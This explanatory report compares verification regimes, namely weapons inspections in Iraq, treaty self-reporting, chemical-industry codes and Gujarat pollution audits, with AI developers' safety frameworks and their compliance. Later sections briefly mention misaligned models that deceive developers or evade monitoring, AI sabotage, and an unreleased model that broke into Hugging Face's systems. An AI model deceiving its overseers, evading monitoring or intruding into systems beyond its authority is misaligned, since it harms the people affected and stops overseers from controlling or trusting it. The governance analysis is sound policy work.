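Suppose that 1,000 parties file reports and 90% of them comply with the rule. All 900 compliant parties submit a clean report, meaning one that discloses no violation. So do 95 of the 100 violators, and the other five give themselves away. Someone now reads a clean report and wants to know how likely it is that the party complies. There are 995 clean reports, and 900 of them come from compliant parties:

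900 ÷ (900 + 95) ≈ 90.5%

A reader who put the chance of compliance at 90% before reading a clean report would raise it only to 90.5% afterward, because violators file clean reports almost as often as those who comply.

Now suppose that inspectors visit all the parties and expose half of the false reports. About 47.5 violators still have a clean result, and the sum becomes:

900 ÷ (900 + 47.5) ≈ 95%

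The chance that a party with a clean result is a violator has fallen from 9.5% to 5%. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption changed | Before any report | After a clean report | After a clean report and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| Only half of the parties comply | 50% | 51.3% | 67.8% |
| 80% of violators file a clean report, not 95% | 90% | 91.8% | 95.7% |
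| Inspectors expose 10% of false reports | 90% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| Inspectors expose 90% of false reports | 90% | 90.5% | 99.0% |

The final figure depends most on the share of parties that comply, which the reader estimated before seeing the report. How much an inspection adds to the report depends mostly on the share of false reports that inspectors expose. If they expose 10%, an inspection adds little, but if they expose 90%, it removes most of the remaining doubt.

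The share of false reports that an inspection exposes is also the easiest number to overestimate. Anyone who thought in September 1991 that a visit had an even chance of exposing a germ factory would have found the clean samples from Al Hakam reassuring. Repeated visits also help less than one might expect. Two independent inspections that each expose half of the false reports would together expose three quarters, and raise confidence in a report that passes both to about 97%. But the visits to the Al Dawrah vaccine plant were not independent, because each team saw the same unaltered building and drew the same conclusion. Researchers can measure how much a factory audit missed by sending a second team, but states rarely allow this for weapons inspections.

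The example also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent party. If they wrongly accused 5% of the compliant parties, a clean result would be almost as reliable as before, since 94.7% of the parties that received one would be compliant. An accusation would be much less reliable, because inspectors would accuse 45 innocent parties, nearly as many as the 47 or 48 violators they exposed.

### What inspection costs and where it fails

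UNSCOM had spent $100 million by the end of 1995 and expected to need about $20 million for 1996. Those figures leave out the staff, aircraft and equipment that governments lent it. By comparison, the annual budget for the entire BWC is a little over $2 million. UNSCOM also covered missiles and chemical weapons, but it inspected only one country.

Biological work took a lot of effort to inspect because so much of the equipment has peaceful uses. UNSCOM monitored 79 biological sites in Iraq, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Some missile parts and chemical ingredients are used only in weapons, so finding one is proof of a weapons program, but UNMOVIC notes that biological equipment offers no such proof. At Al Dawrah, Iraq needed little more than a few brick walls to separate the toxin production from the vaccine plant. Inspectors at such a site have to find out what people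 intended to do with ordinary equipment, so financial records and interviews can be more useful than samples.

The inspectors' right to go anywhere in Iraq led to years of argument. The Security Council had also promised to respect Iraq's sovereignty, and Iraq cited that promise when it objected to inspections of military and intelligence sites. It shut inspectors out of some presidential sites and for a time banned American inspectors. Some of Iraq's suspicion of the inspectors was reasonable. Governments chose and paid almost all of UNSCOM's staff, and UNMOVIC acknowledges a strong perception that the United States had compromised UNSCOM's independence. UNMOVIC employed its own staff instead.

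Companies worry about their secrets in much the same way. The OPCW has strict rules on confidential information. In a statement reposted as OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), its deputy director-general called these rules essential because the inspections are so intrusive. Chemical companies would probably resist inspection without them. But the rules also mean that the public seldom sees the evidence and has to trust the inspectors' conclusions.

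The hardest problem arises when the inspected party is finally telling the truth. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons, along with many of its missiles and chemical weapons, when it should have let inspectors watch. By 1998 it was demanding that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned weapons or certify that it had none. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled the most basic information and had a duty to disclose it. This was sensible after seven years of false declarations, but it meant Iraq had to prove a negative, which UNMOVIC later called "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

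In February 2003 Iraq began digging up the remains of its germ bombs to show that it had destroyed them. When UN inspectors from UNMOVIC withdrew in March, just before the American-led invasion, they had accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs Iraq declared at the time. UNMOVIC and the American team that searched Iraq after the invasion both concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed its stocks of germ agents in 1991, as it had claimed since 1995.

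## Studies that measured the effect of self-reporting and auditing

Iraq's missile programme is a weak test of what monitoring does, because it involved only one country, which was under sanctions. The effect of declarations under the BWC is even harder to test. Researchers can't compare the members that file with similar states that don't, because nobody knows which of them have weapons programmes. Researchers have made more progress in fields where many parties report on themselves and someone can measure what those parties actually do. The most useful studies concern torture, pollution from American chemical plants, and pollution from factories in Gujarat, India.

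### Reports that experts question in public

States that join the UN's Convention against Torture have to report on their own conduct, first within a year and then every four years. This part of the system resembles the BWC's, but a committee of ten independent experts then examines each report, questions a government delegation in public and publishes its conclusions. Human rights groups also send the committee their own accounts of the country. The committee can't punish a government that gives bad answers.

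*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Simmons and Creamer, 2019) was the first systematic study of whether self-reporting under a treaty affects human rights. It found that human rights improved in states that went through repeated rounds of reporting and questioning.

In *The Proof Is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons document four ways a reporting process without penalties could reduce torture. Officials who repeatedly have to defend their government's record may come to accept the standard themselves. Ministries that gather facts for the report find out what happens in their police stations and prisons, and get better at dealing with it. Domestic campaigners can use the experts' criticisms to press the government for change. The process can also influence the law, for instance when judges or legislators take up the committee's conclusions.

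The BWC forms can also help ministries learn, but they are much less likely to have the other effects, because no committee questions the officials, and campaigners can't use a report they aren't allowed to read.

The main doubt about the torture research is that the governments that report may be the ones already trying to end torture. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier article by the same two researchers, found that filing depended heavily on a government's commitment to human rights, its administrative capacity and what neighbouring countries did. A new government that wants to end torture will probably submit its overdue reports and discipline its police in the same few years. Torture would then fall after the reports even if they had no effect. Statisticians can adjust for a country's wealth or level of democracy, but a government's intentions are much harder to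 measure.

Torture also happens in secret, so any measure of it depends on what outsiders discover. This probably makes regular questioning look less effective than it is, because a state that is questioned attracts more attention and may look worse than one that nobody examines.

The research measured the effect of the whole procedure, in which states both file reports and face questions. It can't show what filing alone would have achieved, so it offers little support for reports that are archived without any questions.

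### An industry code without penalties

Responsible Care, a code of conduct for the American chemical industry, included self-reporting but no public questioning. The industry's main trade association created it in 1989, after the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies had fallen from 30% to 14% over a decade. The disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, did the most damage to the industry's reputation.

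Every member of the association had to adopt the code. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress every year, much as AI developers do under their safety frameworks. The company's chief executive signed the result. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside checks and had never expelled a company for failing to follow the code.

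Many economists would expect some companies to join such a scheme for the reputation without doing the work. Others thought it could still succeed, because executives might shame the laggards at meetings and companies could learn better methods from one another. King and Lenox tested this with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of the emissions American factories report each year. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and products.

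Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that compared each company or plant only with itself over time, largely because few companies joined or left once the programme was running. King and Lenox were cautious about calling the code harmful, but more confident that it had not helped.

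Over the same period, the industry's total emissions, adjusted for toxicity, fell by nearly half. A member could have truthfully reported steep cuts and then credited the code. Only the comparison with companies outside the programme shows that the code probably didn't cause them.

That comparison can mislead because companies chose whether to join. The code will look less effective than it is if companies join for protection because they find pollution hard to cut, and more effective than it is if the companies that join were already planning to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using factors that influence whether a company joins but don't directly affect how much a plant pollutes.

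An earlier version of their study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the idea with the chemical company Dow. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member, though nothing had changed in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant's membership would have little to do with its own plans, so it allows a fairer test of the code. The method fails if Dow learns a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana.

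The published study covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of that decline.

The exact figure is somewhat doubtful, because the earlier version, with 2,735 plants, found no statistically significant average effect on pollution per employee. Its likely range ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, and some of its calculations showed a rise of 7–9%. The evidence that the code made pollution worse is therefore weak, but both versions rule out a large improvement.

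Both pairs of researchers also had to rely on the plants' self-reported emissions figures. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported more carefully than other companies and so looked dirtier than they were. If joining the programme made a plant count its emissions more thoroughly, the figures would show a rise in pollution that never happened.

King and Lenox write that a code like this could do harm by acting as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders. A company accused of damaging the environment can reply that it follows accepted industry practice. Once membership reduces outside pressure, managers have less reason to spend money on pollution control.

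The code seems to have worked better against accidents than against routine emissions. In a separate study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked at serious accidents at chemical plants and found that the code improved safety. This is probably because an explosion costs a company much more than routine emissions do and is almost impossible to hide, so managers had their own reasons to follow good advice about preventing one.

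The wider research on voluntary pollution programmes is also divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite two studies that found such programmes quite effective and several that found them useless or counterproductive.

The industry eventually added outside checks. It responded to the research in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care began requiring independent certification of all participants in 2005. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited the study with a direct role in improving the programme. The pollution data in both studies end before 2002, so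 the poor results apply to the code from when members assessed themselves.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants police one another. The institute has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, and in one case the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful and called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Nuclear plants also had few owners and faced little competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the institute's success. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and able to find out how each company is performing.

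### Auditors whom the factories paid

An auditor who depends on a company for work may not be independent of it. The High Court of Gujarat introduced an audit system with this weakness in 1996. Heavily polluting factories had to submit an audit every year, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator.

The system had safeguards against collusion. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same client for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for a false report.

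These rules did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that before the study, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

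The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment, beginning in 2009, on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of them at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
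- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more than the others.

The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise measurements at a sample of these factories to check how accurate the ordinary audits were.

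Those audits greatly understated pollution. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just under the limit, because a narrow pass is less likely to attract attention than a very low reading.

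The table converts the results for all pollutants into numbers per 1,000 readings. The last row is based on the assumption that auditors never failed a reading that the engineers would have passed.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, with rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 557 | 615 |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 845 | 669 |
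| False passes | 288 | 54 |
| Chance that a reported pass was correct | 66% | 92% |

Any given reading had about a 56% chance of being within the limit, and a pass in an ordinary audit by the factory's own auditor raised that chance by only ten percentage points. The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of factories at once. These firms reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned them to than at factories that had hired them, so the difference between the groups was not due to one having more honest auditors. This is strong evidence for the worry that Brundage and colleagues raise about auditors who compete for AI companies' contracts, because it shows how the payment arrangements changed what the same firms reported when doing the same job.

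The factories with assigned auditors also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers had pollution measured at the factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with assigned auditors (a standard deviation is a unit based on how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

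The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the average effect also depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

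Truthful audits could change behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator already punished factories. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them. If the regulator had not punished factories, the same reform might have produced accurate reports without reducing pollution.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory that still chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, even if a central fund pays. If the researchers choose the auditor but nobody rechecks the readings, the factory can offer the auditor a bribe.

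There are some hints about the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy. In the comparison group, auditors became more accurate after the engineers had rechecked one of their clients, which suggests that the risk of a second measurement matters even when the factory pays the auditor. But the researchers randomised neither the change in pay nor the rechecks, so other changes at the time could have contributed.

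Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The factories were small or medium-sized, and around nine in ten made textiles. The audits were also unusually easy to check, because a second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the two readings. When an auditor has to judge whether a company's procedures are good enough, a second auditor may honestly disagree, which makes it harder to base auditors' pay on accuracy.

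Funding is another obstacle to copying the scheme. The researchers raised the central fund for the study, and the fee was nearly twice what factories normally paid. A permanent version would need a levy on the factories or a public budget, and someone other than the factories would have to control the money.

Independent auditing made the submitted reports far more accurate, but it did not significantly increase the number of factories that submitted one. About 30% of the factories in each group submitted no audit in the first year, even though they could be closed for it. Some of these factories said that the rule didn't apply to them, and others had shut down.

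## What AI developers' safety frameworks commit them to

AI developers set their own limits in safety frameworks they can rewrite, whereas the factories in Gujarat had to meet pollution limits set by the state.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first safety framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies each agreed to publish such a framework. Under these Seoul commitments, each company would decide how much risk was too much, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

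When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI, twelve companies had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six had signed but published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed but are on neither list, so between 60% and 70% of the 20 signatories had published. The count dates from the winter of 2025–26, and others may have published since.

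That rate is a little better than the BWC's, but it leaves out companies that never signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, had neither signed nor published a framework.

Frameworks have also become harder to count because new laws require documents that overlap with the voluntary ones. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a "Frontier Governance Framework" for legal purposes, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

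### From a threat to a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. It covers four threats: AI that helps people make known types of chemical or biological weapon, AI that helps them develop new ones, AI that sabotages the organisations relying on it, and AI that automates research, especially research on AI.

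The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that wants to build a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the capability threshold if it can take that specialist's place. Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to thresholds like this one. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

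The policy doesn't specify which tests, or what scores, would show that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it can't yet give that much detail in advance. Its own experts assess the risk and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some passages removed. Colleagues comment on the draft, and the August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of one assessment. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it also publishes an analysis of that model.

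In its policy, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to a wider range of uses. For the whole industry, it recommends protections strong enough that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to get around the filters reliably or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. That would probably require security near the top of a five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally. It could therefore sell a model that had crossed the threshold, with weaker protections than it recommends, and still comply with its policy as long as it published its reasoning.

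Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then send their decision to the board and the trust, which have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway. The officer both oversees the policy and shares in the decision to release, whereas the British lawyers who review weapons only give advice.

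Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it must then match their precautions. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in a close race with at least one careless rival, and in that case it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

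### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. They can accept whatever risk remains, and can decide without the group. A board committee can reverse their decision.

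OpenAI's release of its model Astra is an example of this process. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

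OpenAI also slowed its training that August, so the threshold clearly mattered. But Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that the framework committed OpenAI to halting further development at the Critical level, yet described security measures in detail only for the High level. When a model did reach Critical, outsiders had no detailed published standard for judging the new protections.

Google DeepMind's framework has "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. Stelling and colleagues credit it for tying each level to a recommended degree of security and explaining why. The framework is much vaguer about who makes the decisions.

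| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Thresholds for four threats | High or Critical ability in three areas | Critical capability levels |
| When it promises to stop | In two competitive situations | At the Critical level | No firm promise |
| What it may waive | Its own industry-wide recommendations | Any remaining risk, if leaders accept it | Some added risk, if rivals already pose it |
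| Who decides | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, whom the board can overrule | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Outside review | Compulsory in some cases | Security audits at the High level, other checks at its discretion | Optional advice |

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval, and they can't have a financial interest in the company. About once a year, another outsider checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This is a compliance review in Homewood and colleagues' sense, and the policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from it.

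OpenAI has since done more than its framework commits it to. In November 2026 it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a pilot where four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards on site.

A framework also does little to protect the people who carry it out. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

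### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues compared the 12 frameworks with 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas and scored each company on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked all 780 scores.

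The median was 18%. Anthropic ranked first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Abu Dhabi company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere ranked last with 8%.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion. No company has come close to that, because the good practices are spread across different companies. For example, if one company scores 90% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 10% and 90%, each averages 50%, but a company that copied the better commitment on each criterion would average 90%.

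| Area | Median | With the best commitment on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The scores in the governance row reflect worst on the companies, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Seven of the 12 frameworks don't mention internal audit, and none promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A low score for analysis is partly excusable, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk from an AI system the way engineers measure the risk of a dam failing.

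The 54% figure does not prove that one company could do all of this. Sixteen of the 65 best scores belong to companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier, and a company with a weaker model can more easily make an ambitious promise because it may never have to keep it.

The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a careless company with a good drafter would outscore a careful one that publishes little. A company can also get credit for a threshold that is far too high. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, although the researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

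Other scorers, who also count things like published research, rank the companies differently. For example, AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, but the two are almost level in SaferAI's ranking.

Anthropic's 34% is also out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of its policy. Under the same criteria, version 3 would probably lose points for dropping a promise to pause and gain some for its rules on outside review.

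### What the revisions changed

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in less than three years. By comparison, the members of the BWC have changed their forms once since 1991. The table shows some of the main revisions at four companies.

| Revision | Looser | Tighter or new |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests no longer fixed in advance, and full testing every six months instead of three | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
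| OpenAI, April 2025 | Mass manipulation no longer a tracked risk | Coverage of misaligned models used inside the company |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside testing of safeguards no longer promised | |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Named safety councils and some numerical thresholds removed | A threshold for harmful manipulation |
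| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promise to pause regardless of rivals dropped | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, not all cleared staff | Public notice of every redaction |

Small changes of wording can weaken a commitment. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research used to mention doubling the pace of 2020–2024, but now refers only to "historical rates", which are much harder to check. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, and now says that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for either company's changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or wanted more discretion.

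Critics focused on different parts of OpenAI's April 2025 revision. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) drew attention to the removal of mass manipulation from the framework. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new text clearer and liked its attention to misaligned models, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework covered only specific, measurable dangers already identified. The 2023 version had included a workstream for finding new ones.

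In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework. An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra was approaching the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of that framework dated from 2023.

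Anthropic made the most important change and gave the fullest reasons for it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 replaced that commitment with the company's own plans and separate recommendations for the industry. Anthropic explained that the danger depends on what every developer does. It said that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen".

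The later edits to version 3 show how much can depend on a definition. A model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If a measure of capability normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed of progress would fit two years' growth into one, making it grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

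Suppose instead that progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the normal rate. AI has then doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because steady progress is not a sign of runaway acceleration. That decision is defensible, but the threshold also determines when outside review can become compulsory and when Anthropic must consider whether to delay, so the company was deciding when its own strictest duties would begin.

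### Whether flexible frameworks bind anyone

Detailed rules have gone out of date quickly, which is a good argument for frameworks that leave the choice of tests open. Anthropic found in 2024 that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and that testing every three months made teams rush. A company that had to keep using an obsolete test might comply with its framework and learn nothing about its newest model.

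It is a much weaker argument for leaving open who decides, who checks and what happens after a bad result, because none of that depends on the science of AI. Governance is also where the companies fall furthest short of what their peers have already promised.

The case for dropping the promise to pause is about competition. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected some readers to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, weighs the new text's greater honesty against the risk that other developers will weaken their own frameworks.

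Karnofsky is right that the old promise was never as firm as it sounded, but this also supports the critics. Anthropic withdrew the promise before the situation it feared had arisen. Anyone who had relied on the promise to restrain the company in a race would have lost that protection just as the race was becoming more likely. An honest statement of what a company will do is more useful than a promise it expects to break, but it doesn't constrain the company.

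Stelling and colleagues raise a further problem with frameworks that measure risk against competitors. Two developers might each allow themselves to relax a safeguard if the other has a weaker one. If one weakens a safeguard, the other may follow, and the first can then use that to justify weakening its own further. Both could end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with, without either breaking its own rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had clauses of roughly this kind when the researchers scored them. It is also reasonable to worry that a developer that never adjusts may lose its place to a less careful one, but the company that wants to relax its safeguards is usually the one that judges how careful its rivals are.

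These documents can still influence what companies do. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold well before Astra, and reaching it led the company to pause some training for two weeks. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned run. Anthropic also sets itself public goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, three months early. Anthropic both set the goal and judged that it had met it, but the deadline seems to have focused people's work. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better understood as tools for companies' internal risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

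Companies can also stop when no rule requires it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses.

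A developer could make its framework more binding and still update it as the science changes. Anthropic already publishes every version with a log of changes, which makes weakened commitments easy to spot. But it may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, and its board only has to consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving the text. Requiring a few months' notice before weakening any commitment, or giving someone outside the company a veto, would still let a developer replace a bad test quickly, but would stop it from removing a safeguard as soon as it became inconvenient.

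## Whether AI developers have followed their own frameworks

Anyone can compare two versions of a developer's framework, but it is harder to tell whether the company followed the version in force, because most of what a framework requires happens in private. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, tracks AI companies' safety policies and looks for violations. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, in Journal of Cyber Policy, summarises the group's February 2025 scorecard. The group is openly critical of self-regulation, and it found that companies had not kept all their Seoul promises, but it also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons.

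A company breaches its framework when it plainly fails to do what the text requires. Some accusations don't meet that standard, because the company and its critics read the text differently or because the company changed the rule before it applied.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having reached the High threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. At that threshold, the framework requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or getting around their monitoring.

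OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that the company had monitored such models internally for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this kind of monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required safeguards and thereby breaking a new California law that obliges large developers to follow their frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had already explained its reasoning in the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to the card, OpenAI had meant to require these safeguards only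 for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its entry for High cybersecurity, but in the column that describes the risk. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard is unnecessary when the risk it addresses is absent. A second table gives this argument some support, because it calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model combines long-range autonomy with High ability in any area. That rule would add little for cybersecurity if High ability alone already triggered the safeguards.

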